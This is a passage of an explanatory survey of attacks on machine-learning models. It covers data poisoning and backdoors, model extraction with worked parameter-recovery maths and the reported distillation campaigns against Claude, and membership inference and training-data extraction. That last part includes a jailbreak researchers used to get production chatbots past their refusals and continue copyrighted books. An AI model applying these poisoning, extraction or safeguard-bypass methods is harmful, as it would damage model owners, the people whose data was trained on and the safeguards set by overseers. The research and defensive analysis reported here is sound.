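### Fine-tuning services and shared training

Customers who buy fine-tuning from a company can deliberately poison the model. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Such customers don't need a hidden trigger, because they will use the model themselves. Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken refusals, so a company can't assume that a customer meant harm just because their model has become less safe.

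An attacker who slips examples into someone else's fine-tuning data has more reason to hide. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites an attack that poisoned 0.1% of the data used to teach a model to follow instructions and raised the share of negative answers on the attacker's chosen subject from zero to 40%.

Federated learning gives attackers direct access to the parameters. Participants such as phones or hospitals each train a copy of a shared model on their own data and send back only the changes, which a central server averages:

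new model = old model + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n.

Here each u is one participant's update. An attacker who wants to replace the shared model with a model X can send u = n·(X − old model). Averaging cancels the factor n, so if the honest updates are small, the new model ends up close to X. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018, planting backdoors with one malicious participant in a single round.

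Servers can respond with robust aggregation, capping the size of each update or replacing the average with something like a median so that a single extreme value has little influence. These rules work best when honest updates are similar, but participants have different data, so their updates vary. In 2019, Moran Baruch and colleagues got past several such rules by keeping malicious updates within the normal range of variation. A stricter rule would catch more attackers, but it would also exclude an honest hospital with unusual patients. Some systems encrypt individual updates so that the server sees only their sum, which protects participants' privacy but makes a suspicious update very difficult to inspect.

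### Poisoning as protest and protection

Some people poison data to defend their own work. Glaze, a free tool that Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago released in 2023, makes small changes to an artist's pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong style. The same group's Nightshade, released in January 2024, is meant to damage models whose developers take pictures without permission. It alters a picture of a dog so that an image generator's internal description of it resembles that of a cat, much as Shafahi's team did with dogs and fish. A generator trained on enough of these pictures draws cats when asked for dogs. The Nightshade paper reports that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt the images of one subject produced by Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used generator. So few are enough because a large training set contains relatively few pictures of any one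 subject.

Such tools put the artist at a disadvantage, because the artist can't alter a picture again once someone has copied it, while a developer can wait for a better way to clean it. In 2025 Hanna Foerster and colleagues published LightShed, which recognises nearly all pictures treated with Nightshade and removes much of the alteration. Artists still benefit if cleaning the pictures costs developers more than asking permission or leaving them alone, and Nightshade's makers describe this as its purpose.

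Activists have also targeted language models. Nepenthes, a program from January 2025, traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages and can feed them nonsense. The organisers of Poison Fountain, which The Register reported on in January 2026, ask website owners to pass crawlers computer code containing subtle errors. They were encouraged by the 250-document study, but that study is about a backdoor, which has no effect without its trigger. Making a model worse in general is availability poisoning, and Halder and colleagues found that the damage it does depends on the share of bad data. A few hundred documents would therefore have no noticeable effect. Nonsense is also the easiest kind of poison to filter out, so faulty code that looks normal is more likely to reach a model.

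### Filtering and detection

A filter has to be extremely good to stop an attack that needs only 250 documents. If the filter catches 99% of poisoned pages, the attacker can publish 25,000 to get 250 through. Random characters are easy to filter out, but a plausible note about a software update is not, and Hu's team found that such notes were more effective as poison. The lists of numbers in Clarke's experiments contained nothing suspicious, and training a model on them as a test would not have revealed a problem either, because they had no effect until somebody added the clean data.

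Some developers have another model rewrite training text before they use it, and *Be Kind, Rewrite* proposes this as a defence. Rewriting should destroy a trigger that depends on exact wording. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the false claims about brands, because a faithful rewrite preserves the text's meaning. Rewriting is therefore a reasonable defence against the attack in the 250-document study but a poor one against propaganda.

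Detecting poisoning in the finished model is no easier. Hu's poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pre-training and the clean one 58.3%, so ordinary tests of ability don't tell them apart. For image classifiers, Bolun Wang and colleagues proposed Neural Cleanse in 2019. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model put every picture in that class. A class that needs a much smaller patch than the others probably has a backdoor. The method struggles with triggers that cover most of the picture, and it doesn't transfer well to language models, which can produce any text instead of choosing from a short list of classes.

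Watching what a model does is often more practical. An agent with a backdoor eventually has to run a command or use a tool, and the operator can check that action whatever the trigger was. *SilentCall* proposes a series of such checks, which caught every hidden tool call in a test on 10,007 cases and wrongly flagged 1.73% of harmless ones. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would raise about 17 false alarms, which a company could tolerate if a person reviewed them. But checks on actions don't catch a chatbot that has learned to favour one brand, because it might properly recommend that brand anyway.

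## Model extraction: copying a model through its answers

Someone who wants to copy a model often needs only an account, because each answer reveals a little about how the model computes its answers. Poisoning a model, by contrast, requires getting something into its training data.

Some attackers recover a model's parameters, but more often they train a new model to give the same answers, with different parameters and perhaps a different design. An attacker may also want just one fact about the architecture, such as the width of the network's layers, which companies usually keep secret. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes accuracy, where the copy does the job as well as the original, from fidelity, where it gives the same answers on every input, including the wrong ones. A competitor cares about accuracy, while fidelity matters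 more to an attacker preparing adversarial examples.

### Solving for the parameters

Suppose a lender sells access to a logistic regression, a simple model that estimates from three numbers the probability p that a borrower will default:

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b.

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ and the bias b are secret. But anyone who sees p can undo the curve, because z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in four unknowns, and four suitable queries are enough:

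| Input | Probability returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Equation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, 0) | 26.89% | −1.0 | b = −1.0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 73.11% | 1.0 | w₁ + b = 1.0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 18.24% | −1.5 | w₂ + b = −1.5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 50.00% | 0 | w₃ + b = 0 |

The weights are 2, −0.5 and 1, and the bias is −1. Other inputs would work too, as long as no equation follows from the others. For example, a query halfway between two earlier ones would give only the average of two equations the attacker already has.

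Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method against cloud services that let customers train a model and charge other people to query it. Copying a model with d features takes d + 1 queries. The logistic regressions they copied took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and every copy agreed with its original on all the inputs they tested. At Google's prices, a copy would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used, so copying a model can be far cheaper than training it.

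The researchers attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, they copied a classifier of handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Decision trees, which sort an input through a series of questions until it reaches a "leaf", need a different attack because they have no curve to undo. The confidence score often identifies the leaf, so an attacker can change one feature at a time and work out the questions from when the score changes. Copying two trees on a service called BigML took 1,150 and 4,013 queries.

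### Training a substitute

A neural network's answers also give equations in its parameters, but nobody can solve them with a formula. The attacker instead sends many inputs x₁, x₂, … to the victim's model f, records the answers, and trains a substitute f̂ to

minimise the average of loss(f̂(xᵢ), f(xᵢ)).

The attacker trains the copy in the ordinary way, but with the victim model's answers in place of correct labels. Probabilities make better training data than bare labels, because "70% cat, 25% fox" also shows how the victim model ranks the alternatives.

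Tramèr and colleagues tried model extraction on a small neural network with 2,225 parameters. With 1,112 queries, their copy agreed with the original on 98.2% of test records and 94.3% of random inputs. With 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, agreement exceeded 99.9% on both. Copying a language model with 7 billion parameters would take 35 billion queries at the same ratio, but a competitor may need fewer, since a useful imitation doesn't have to agree with the original on random inputs.

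Developers call this training method distillation, and they routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A language model's answers are usually only text, so the substitute learns to write what the original wrote. The most valuable text is the model's step-by-step reasoning, which shows how it reached an answer.

### The last layer of a commercial language model

Until 2024, nobody had recovered exact parameters from a large commercial language model. The methods that worked on small networks relied on particular kinds of arithmetic and on inputs that an attacker could vary by tiny amounts, which isn't possible with a prompt made of words. Carlini and colleagues instead started with the last layer.

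A language model turns a prompt into a list of h numbers, the hidden state. The last layer multiplies this list by W, a table of parameters with h columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary, to give every token a raw score. A final step converts the scores to probabilities. The vocabulary is much larger than h. For example, one of Meta's LLaMA models has 32,000 tokens and an h of 4,096.

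Each list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the h columns of W. If h were 2, an attacker could calculate any third list of scores from two independent ones, however many tokens the vocabulary had. The attacker collects lists for many random prompts, stacks them into a matrix, and finds its rank, which is the size of the largest set of lists in which none can be calculated from the others. The rank stops rising once there are more than h prompts, and its final value is h.

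Computers round their arithmetic, so no list is an exact mixture of others. The researchers used a singular value decomposition, which measures how much the lists vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose h is 2,048, the drop came almost exactly at that number. The method's estimates were also within one of the true value for four other open models. It gave 757 for the smallest version of GPT-2, whose official h is 768, because that model uses only about 757 dimensions.

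The same decomposition gives the last layer in a scrambled form, W·G, where G is an unknown table of h by h numbers. The scores alone don't determine G, because an earlier part of the model could undo the scrambling and leave every answer unchanged. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how a normalisation step just before the last layer narrows the possibilities. The step puts all the hidden states on a sphere, which leaves only a rotation or reflection unknown. The paper also looks one layer deeper, where the pattern of outputs can reveal a bottleneck, though detecting one falls far short of recovering parameters.

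No commercial service returned complete lists of scores. OpenAI's service returned the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, which has legitimate uses such as restricting a model to a fixed set of answers. An attacker can use a large bias to bring hidden tokens into the top five. Comparing their log-probabilities with that of a reference token, and allowing for the known bias, gives the relative scores of four tokens per query.

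With OpenAI's permission, the team attacked five of its models:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five dimensions. After the researchers allowed for G, the parameters they recovered from ada and babbage had a typical error below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 for a random guess. To protect the parameters of the other three models, they didn't extract the last layer of those models. They also deleted what they had taken.

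The last layer is a small part of a model. In the LLaMA model above, it has 131 million of the about 7 billion parameters, or roughly 2%. The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the rest of the model. But the layer's width is a clue to the size of the whole model, which OpenAI and Google had declined to publish.

Both companies changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. The researchers suggested several fixes, such as removing the bias option or refusing queries that combine it with log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities altogether isn't a complete fix, because an attacker who can still set biases can adjust them until a different token ranks first. The researchers' best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of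 a query when log-probabilities were available.

An attacker can also learn about a model from side channels, which are physical traces of its computation such as timing or memory use. Carlini and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which an attacker running a program on the same server as a language model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers. This attack requires the ability to run code on that server, which a customer who only sends queries does not have.

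### The distillation campaigns

In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had distilled its models. Google reported in February 2026 that somebody had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts in an attempt to copy its reasoning, but did not name a company. The most detailed accusations have come from Anthropic, which does not sell access to its Claude models in China.

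In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic wrote to US senators about Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. The letter cited 25,000 accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* gave much larger figures and added Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and Xiaomi to the companies accused.

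| Anthropic's statement | Company accused | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 | – |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | not given | over 3.4 million | – |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | not given | over 13 million | – |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | April to June | nearly 29 million | – |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
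| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The tenfold difference between the February and September figures is not a reliable measure of how much copying grew, because the periods differ, the two Alibaba counts overlap, and Anthropic had improved its detection in the meantime. The exchanges also served very different purposes. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic found that Moonshot had passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as coming from its Kimi model. That is closer to unauthorised resale than to model extraction, though Moonshot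 also saved some of the replies for training.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi sent their users' conversations to Claude, including names, company data and working passwords.

Anthropic bases its attributions on IP addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it competes with these companies and argues in the February statement that distillation strengthens the case for limiting China's access to advanced chips.

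The US government has taken Anthropic's side. In September 2026, three security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It calls distillation the core of their development strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew. However, its list of models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out later. The list is meant to explain DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, but by the advisory's own account R1 appeared in early 2025, before either of them was released.

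The advisory also says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, its model of July 2026, on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, agrees that distillation contributed but thinks it was "nothing close to the whole story". K3 is very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and a preliminary score put it on the existing trend for Chinese models. Mowshowitz's account of K3 is more convincing, because investigators can tell from query logs that a company collected training data, but not how much worse its model would have been without it.

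China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation about K3 and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter for the state-run Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, when Alibaba had not yet answered a request for comment. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and the allegations an attempt to hold China back. Three months later, Anthropic said that SenseTime had trained on Claude conversations bought from data vendors.

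American officials began to discuss penalties in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions could follow within weeks, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* reported, while Nvidia's chief urged the government to let American firms use Chinese models. OpenAI's president would not then confirm that Moonshot had distilled its models, but by 30 September OpenAI was making that accusation itself, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. China had meanwhile threatened countermeasures against any attempt to restrict its models. On 20 November, a joint report by House committees, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), recommended imposing costs on "illicit extraction". It also found that American firms were helping to supply the training data.

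### Attack, breach of contract or ordinary practice

Anthropic describes distillation as "a widely used and legitimate training method", so using the technique does not by itself make a campaign an attack. When the February accusations came out, Fortune (2026) asked where industry standard practice begins, and said the three companies were accused of violating corporate law. Anthropic's statement alleges only breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

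It is normal for a developer to distil its own model, or an open model whose licence allows it. A customer who pays for access under its own name and trains a rival model on the answers has probably broken a contract, but the model has worked as its owner intended. Using fake accounts makes the case worse, but this is ordinary fraud that could be committed against any online service.

The clearest attacks make the model output what its owner withholds. Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning and normally returns a summary or an encrypted reference. Anthropic says that Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek used specially designed requests to extract the reasoning. One unnamed lab tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and then scaled up the few that worked. Like evasion, these attacks exploit how a model processes its inputs.

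Systematic copying through ordinary questions is harder to classify. The research literature counts it as model extraction, since Tramèr's team copied models without deception, and how a product was copied makes little difference to the company that owns it. But each question on its own looks like normal use. Whether such copying is an attack depends on its purpose and the owner's permission, so a count of "distillation attacks" partly measures violations of terms of service.

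### Limits, rounding, watermarks and monitoring

Rate limits work poorly against both very small and very large extraction attacks. A limit low enough to stop someone who needs 41 queries would make a service useless. Large campaigns spread their traffic across many accounts. The 29 million exchanges in Anthropic's letter, spread over 25,000 accounts, average about 1,160 per account for the whole campaign, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Alibaba's later peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from some 3,500 accounts, or more than 800 per account, would be easier to spot.

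Rounding the output barely protects the lender's model. If the service returned whole percentages (27, 73, 18 and 50), the attacker would calculate weights of 1.99, −0.52 and 0.99 and a bias of −0.99, and could improve on those with a few more queries. Returning only the label helps more, though honest customers would lose the confidence scores too. Tramèr and colleagues, extending Lowd and Meek's 2005 method, still copied models with over 99% agreement, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. For their small neural network, that could raise the bill from about $6 to $560 at Google's minimum price at the time, which might deter a customer trying to save money but not a competitor.

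For text, the nearest equivalent to rounding is to show only a summary of the model's reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. The NSA, CISA and FBI go further and recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. If the suspicion is wrong, a paying customer gets a worse answer without knowing it. Their advisory says the Chinese companies already check the quality of what they collect for signs of such countermeasures.

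A watermark in text is a slight statistical preference for certain words, which readers don't notice but the owner can test for. In 2024, Tom Sander and colleagues showed that a model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of this preference, and that a test could detect them even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. A watermark could therefore supply evidence from the copy itself, which the accusations against Chinese companies largely lack. It can't prevent copying, and a copier who rewrites the text before training would probably weaken the mark.

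Account monitoring has been the most effective defence so far, but its record is mixed. Anthropic looks for many accounts sending similar requests, tries to trace them to one organisation, and asks suspicious customers to prove their identity. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool. In February, Anthropic described a reseller running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Stronger safeguards on Fable's hacking skills made Zhipu give up on that model, but Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model.

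Monitoring also misses conversations that ordinary users have and someone else later sells. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, is right that these are harder to stop than direct campaigns, but seems optimistic in considering direct campaigns fairly simple to stop. A reseller can log what its customers ask and what Claude replies, then sell the transcripts to a lab that has never opened an account. Anthropic says MiniMax set up such a reseller through a shell company, offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

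## Privacy attacks: recovering training data from a deployed model

In a privacy attack, the attacker queries a finished model to learn about its training data. Model extraction also relies on queries, but it mainly costs the model's owner money, while privacy attacks mostly harm the people whose records the owner used for training, who may not know the model exists.

### What the attacker learns

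Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, but its membership can reveal something new about the person. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, an attacker who learns that someone's record was in the data also learns that the person has the disease.

Model inversion produces a typical example of a class instead of an actual record. Against a face recogniser, the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts an image until the model is as confident as possible that it shows a certain person, which produces a blurred likeness. Another kind of inversion uses a model's output to guess something hidden about the person the output describes. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, point out that such a guess may have little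 to do with the training data. If a model has correctly learned that a visible trait goes with a genetic risk, anyone can use it to infer that risk for people who were never in the data, and the developer can't prevent this without making the model useless.

Property inference reveals a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of women. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) mentions a classifier trained on bitcoin logs that could reveal whether the machines producing the logs had been patched against two well-known processor flaws. The attacker usually trains many models, some on data with the property and some without, then trains another classifier to tell the two groups apart by their parameters. Later versions need only queries to the model, according to the 2025 security survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge").

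Training data extraction recovers the records themselves, often word for word. It reveals more than the other privacy attacks and mainly threatens generative models, which can output whole passages of their training data.

### From the loss test to likelihood ratios

Training reduces the loss on the training data, so an unusually low loss on a record suggests that the record was there. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) introduced the simplest membership test:

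answer "member" if L(θ, x, y) < τ,

where τ is a threshold the attacker chooses. The test works best on an overfitted model, which does much better on its training data than on new data. The same paper showed mathematically that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible, but that attacks can also work without it.

Shokri and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether a record was in the target model's training data. The attacker trains several "shadow models" on data similar to the target's, using the same cloud service if possible. Because the attacker chose the shadow models' training data, they can correctly label each output "in" or "out". The classifier learns from these labelled outputs how predictions on training records differ from predictions on other records, and the attacker then applies it to the target's predictions.

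The attack's median accuracy was 94% against models that Google's service had trained on 10,000 shopping records, compared with 50% for guessing. It was 74% against models from Amazon's service, and above 70% against a model trained on hospital discharge records from Texas. An attacker with no similar data could make up records by querying the target model, and still reached 90% against the Google models.

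A single threshold works badly because some records are much easier than others. A model will probably recognise a clear photograph of a ship whether or not it trained on that photograph. Carlini's team therefore estimated how models behave on each record with and without training on it. They trained up to 256 shadow models on random halves of the data, so that half of the models had trained on any given record. For each model, they took the probability p that it gave the correct label and converted it to ln(p/(1 − p)), the same formula that undid the lender's curve in model extraction. The converted values roughly follow a bell curve, so the attacker can fit one curve to the "in" models and another to the "out" models, then calculate

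Λ = (height of the "in" curve at the target's value) / (height of the "out" curve there).

A Λ well above 1 is evidence of membership. Suppose the target gives the correct label a probability of 98.2%, a converted value of 4, for each of two photographs, and all the standard deviations are 1. For an odd photograph, the "in" models average 4 and the "out" models average 2, so Λ is about 7.4. For an easy photograph, the averages are 5.5 and 5, so Λ is about 0.5, which is slight evidence against membership. The loss test would give the same result for both photographs because their loss is the same, 0.018.

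### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose that 1,000 of a town's 100,000 residents are in the training data of a model for some illness, and an attacker tests whether each resident is in that data. The attack flags 60% of the members (its true positive rate) and 40% of the non-members (its false positive rate). It would be 60% accurate on a sample with equal numbers of members and non-members. In the town, it flags 600 members and 39,600 non-members, so a flagged person has only a 1.5% chance of being a member.

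Another attack flags 2.2% of the training set's members and 0.001% of non-members. Its accuracy on equal numbers of each is 51.1%, hardly better than guessing. But among 1,000 members and 100,000 non-members, it would flag 22 members and about one non-member. A blackmailer could act on that list, so the members on it have lost their privacy even though the attack misses most members.

The second attack's rates are those that Carlini and colleagues measured for their likelihood-ratio test on CIFAR-10. They compared it with earlier attacks on the same kind of model, including one by Yunhui Long and colleagues that makes confident guesses only about unusual records:

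| Attack on CIFAR-10 models | Accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Members found at 0.001% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss test | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models, as in Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

The attack by Long's team has the lowest accuracy but finds more members than either of the first two at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The loss test is useless for showing that a model was trained on a particular picture, since only 48% of the pictures in the lowest-loss 1% were members. It is good at ruling membership out, since every picture in the highest-loss 1% was a non-member.

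The likelihood-ratio test takes a lot of computing because it requires training many models. Training 256 CIFAR-10 models one after another takes roughly a day, at about six minutes each, but nobody can train hundreds of copies of a commercial language model.

### Extracting text from language models

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, attacked GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They generated 600,000 passages with it and searched them for memorised training text. Selecting passages by low loss alone mostly turned up trivial text, such as the numbers from 1 to 100 or a repeated phrase. They got better results by comparing GPT-2's loss with another measure of predictability, such as how far an ordinary file-compression program could shrink the passage. If a passage has a low loss but compresses badly, the model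 has probably memorised it.

The team picked 1,800 candidates using various combinations of methods, and OpenAI checked them against the training data. GPT-2 had memorised 604 of them, or about a third. The best combination was right 67% of the time. The memorised passages included contact details for 16 private individuals, and one gave a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of the passages had appeared in only one document. GPT-2 memorised this text even though its loss on its training data was only about 10% lower than on new text. Many people had assumed that a model that wasn't overfitted would not memorise its data.

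Since all of GPT-2's training data came from public web pages, the attack exposed no secrets. But publishing a phone number as the contact for a software project is different from having a chatbot give it to strangers.

The 604 passages were a minute fraction of the training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that models repeated far more training data than anyone could check by hand. They searched nine terabytes of public text for exact copies of model output at least 50 tokens long. Such copies made up as much as 1.4% of the output of open models.

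ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) seemed much safer at first, leaking training data at a rate of 0.02%. The rate rose about 150-fold when the team found a kind of prompt that made it drop its conversational style and produce text resembling raw web pages. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs they examined, 16.9% contained personal information that they could confirm in the public collection.

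The true amount was probably larger, because when the team searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found copies of 150, whereas the collection contained only 70. They reported the weakness to OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. The method didn't work on any other production model they tried, so the finding is better evidence of memorisation in general than of how easily one could attack another chatbot.

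### Whole books

More recent work has looked for much longer texts. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested a range of models with published parameters on 200 books. The amount memorised varied enormously by book and by model, and in extreme cases a model had memorised a whole book. The accompanying paper, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), reconstructed one such book from a single short prompt.

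Commercial chatbots have filters and training meant to prevent this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked the model to continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the team used a simple automated jailbreak, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without one. The team counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

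| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The table isn't a fair ranking, because the team used different settings for each model. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have memorised more than the table shows. The book isn't typical either, since most experiments recovered 10% or less, even though the team mostly chose books that an open model was known to have memorised. All four models are now old.

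A famous novel exists online in many copies and is widely quoted, so these rates don't carry over to a private email that appears once. The rates matter more for copyright. Ahmed and colleagues note that judges in two American cases found that the authors who sued had not offered strong evidence that the models could reproduce their work.

Matching text does not always prove memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes tests in which models copy text from the prompt, and do so just as well when that text was never in their training data. It argues for running every test on comparable new text too. Ahmed's team ran a similar check with a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none could continue even its opening.

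Counting only exact copies can also miss memorisation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a model that had no measurable chance of continuing a passage exactly, but an 86% chance of producing a version within five small edits. Refusals may conceal memorised text without removing it from the model. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), fine-tuned models reproduced passages from books when given only descriptions of the plot.

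### Membership tests that measured dates

Membership inference on large language models has a much weaker record than extraction. A proper test needs members and non-members drawn at random from the same source. Few developers publish such a split, so many researchers built their own, using documents from before a model's training cut-off as members and later ones as non-members. Attacks seemed to work well when tested on these collections.

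Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups by counting words, without using the language model at all. The table compares how well it and published attacks rank members above non-members (the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing):

| Test collection | Published attack on a language model | Word counts alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia articles on events | 0.74 | 0.99 |
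| Copyrighted books | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Scientific papers | 0.68 | 0.69 |

For the Wikipedia articles, the most useful words were years, such as "2014" and "2023", so an attack with a high score might have detected only that an article was old. The scientific papers came from an earlier study led by Meeus, which also tested old books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. That study matched the books by original publication date, but the library's standard wording had changed over the years. Even after Meeus's team cut the first and last tenth of each book, word counts reached 0.89, partly because books added to the library later contained fewer old spellings and slurs.

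The team then tried nine attacks on Pythia, whose developers had set aside random test data. None did significantly better than guessing. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two explanations. A model trained only once on each of billions of passages may retain little trace of most of them. Membership is also hard to define for text, because a "non-member" article may share many sentences with training documents. Removing such articles can make the test less reliable, because those that remain are unusual and easy to tell apart from training documents by their words.

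Even random splits can mislead if they are small. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) found that one attack's AUC ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 depending on the random subset of data used. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds larger clean tests from open models saved partway through training. Data used for training after the save are non-members for the saved version, and they come from the same shuffled collection as the members.

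*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that no membership inference attack, however good, can prove that a model was trained on a particular document unless one can sample comparable documents that the developer left out. That seems right for a newspaper that wants to show a company trained on its articles. The newspaper needs to know how often the test would wrongly flag an unused article, and it has no comparable unused articles to test.

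The criticism doesn't apply to several results. Shokri's and Carlini's experiments with classifiers compared records from the same collection, so differences in date couldn't explain their success. The extraction of passages from GPT-2 doesn't depend on the disputed tests, because OpenAI confirmed that the passages were in the training data.

Membership inference also works on language models to some extent when the attacker has enough computing power to run a strong test. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random subsets of web text. With 128 shadow models, the likelihood-ratio test beat guessing at every size, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions and was 0.553 for the largest model.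 The attack worked better when training data was repeated. Training a small model for two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could detect that a passage was in a model's training data and how easily they could extract it. A model that resists membership tests may therefore still repeat its training data.

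### Removing duplicates

Repeated text is much easier to extract. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that when a sequence occurred 10 times in the training data, a model generated it about 1,000 times as often as a sequence that occurred once. Removing duplicates made their models considerably safer against extraction. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that models trained on deduplicated data predicted text as well as models trained on the original data, and sometimes better.

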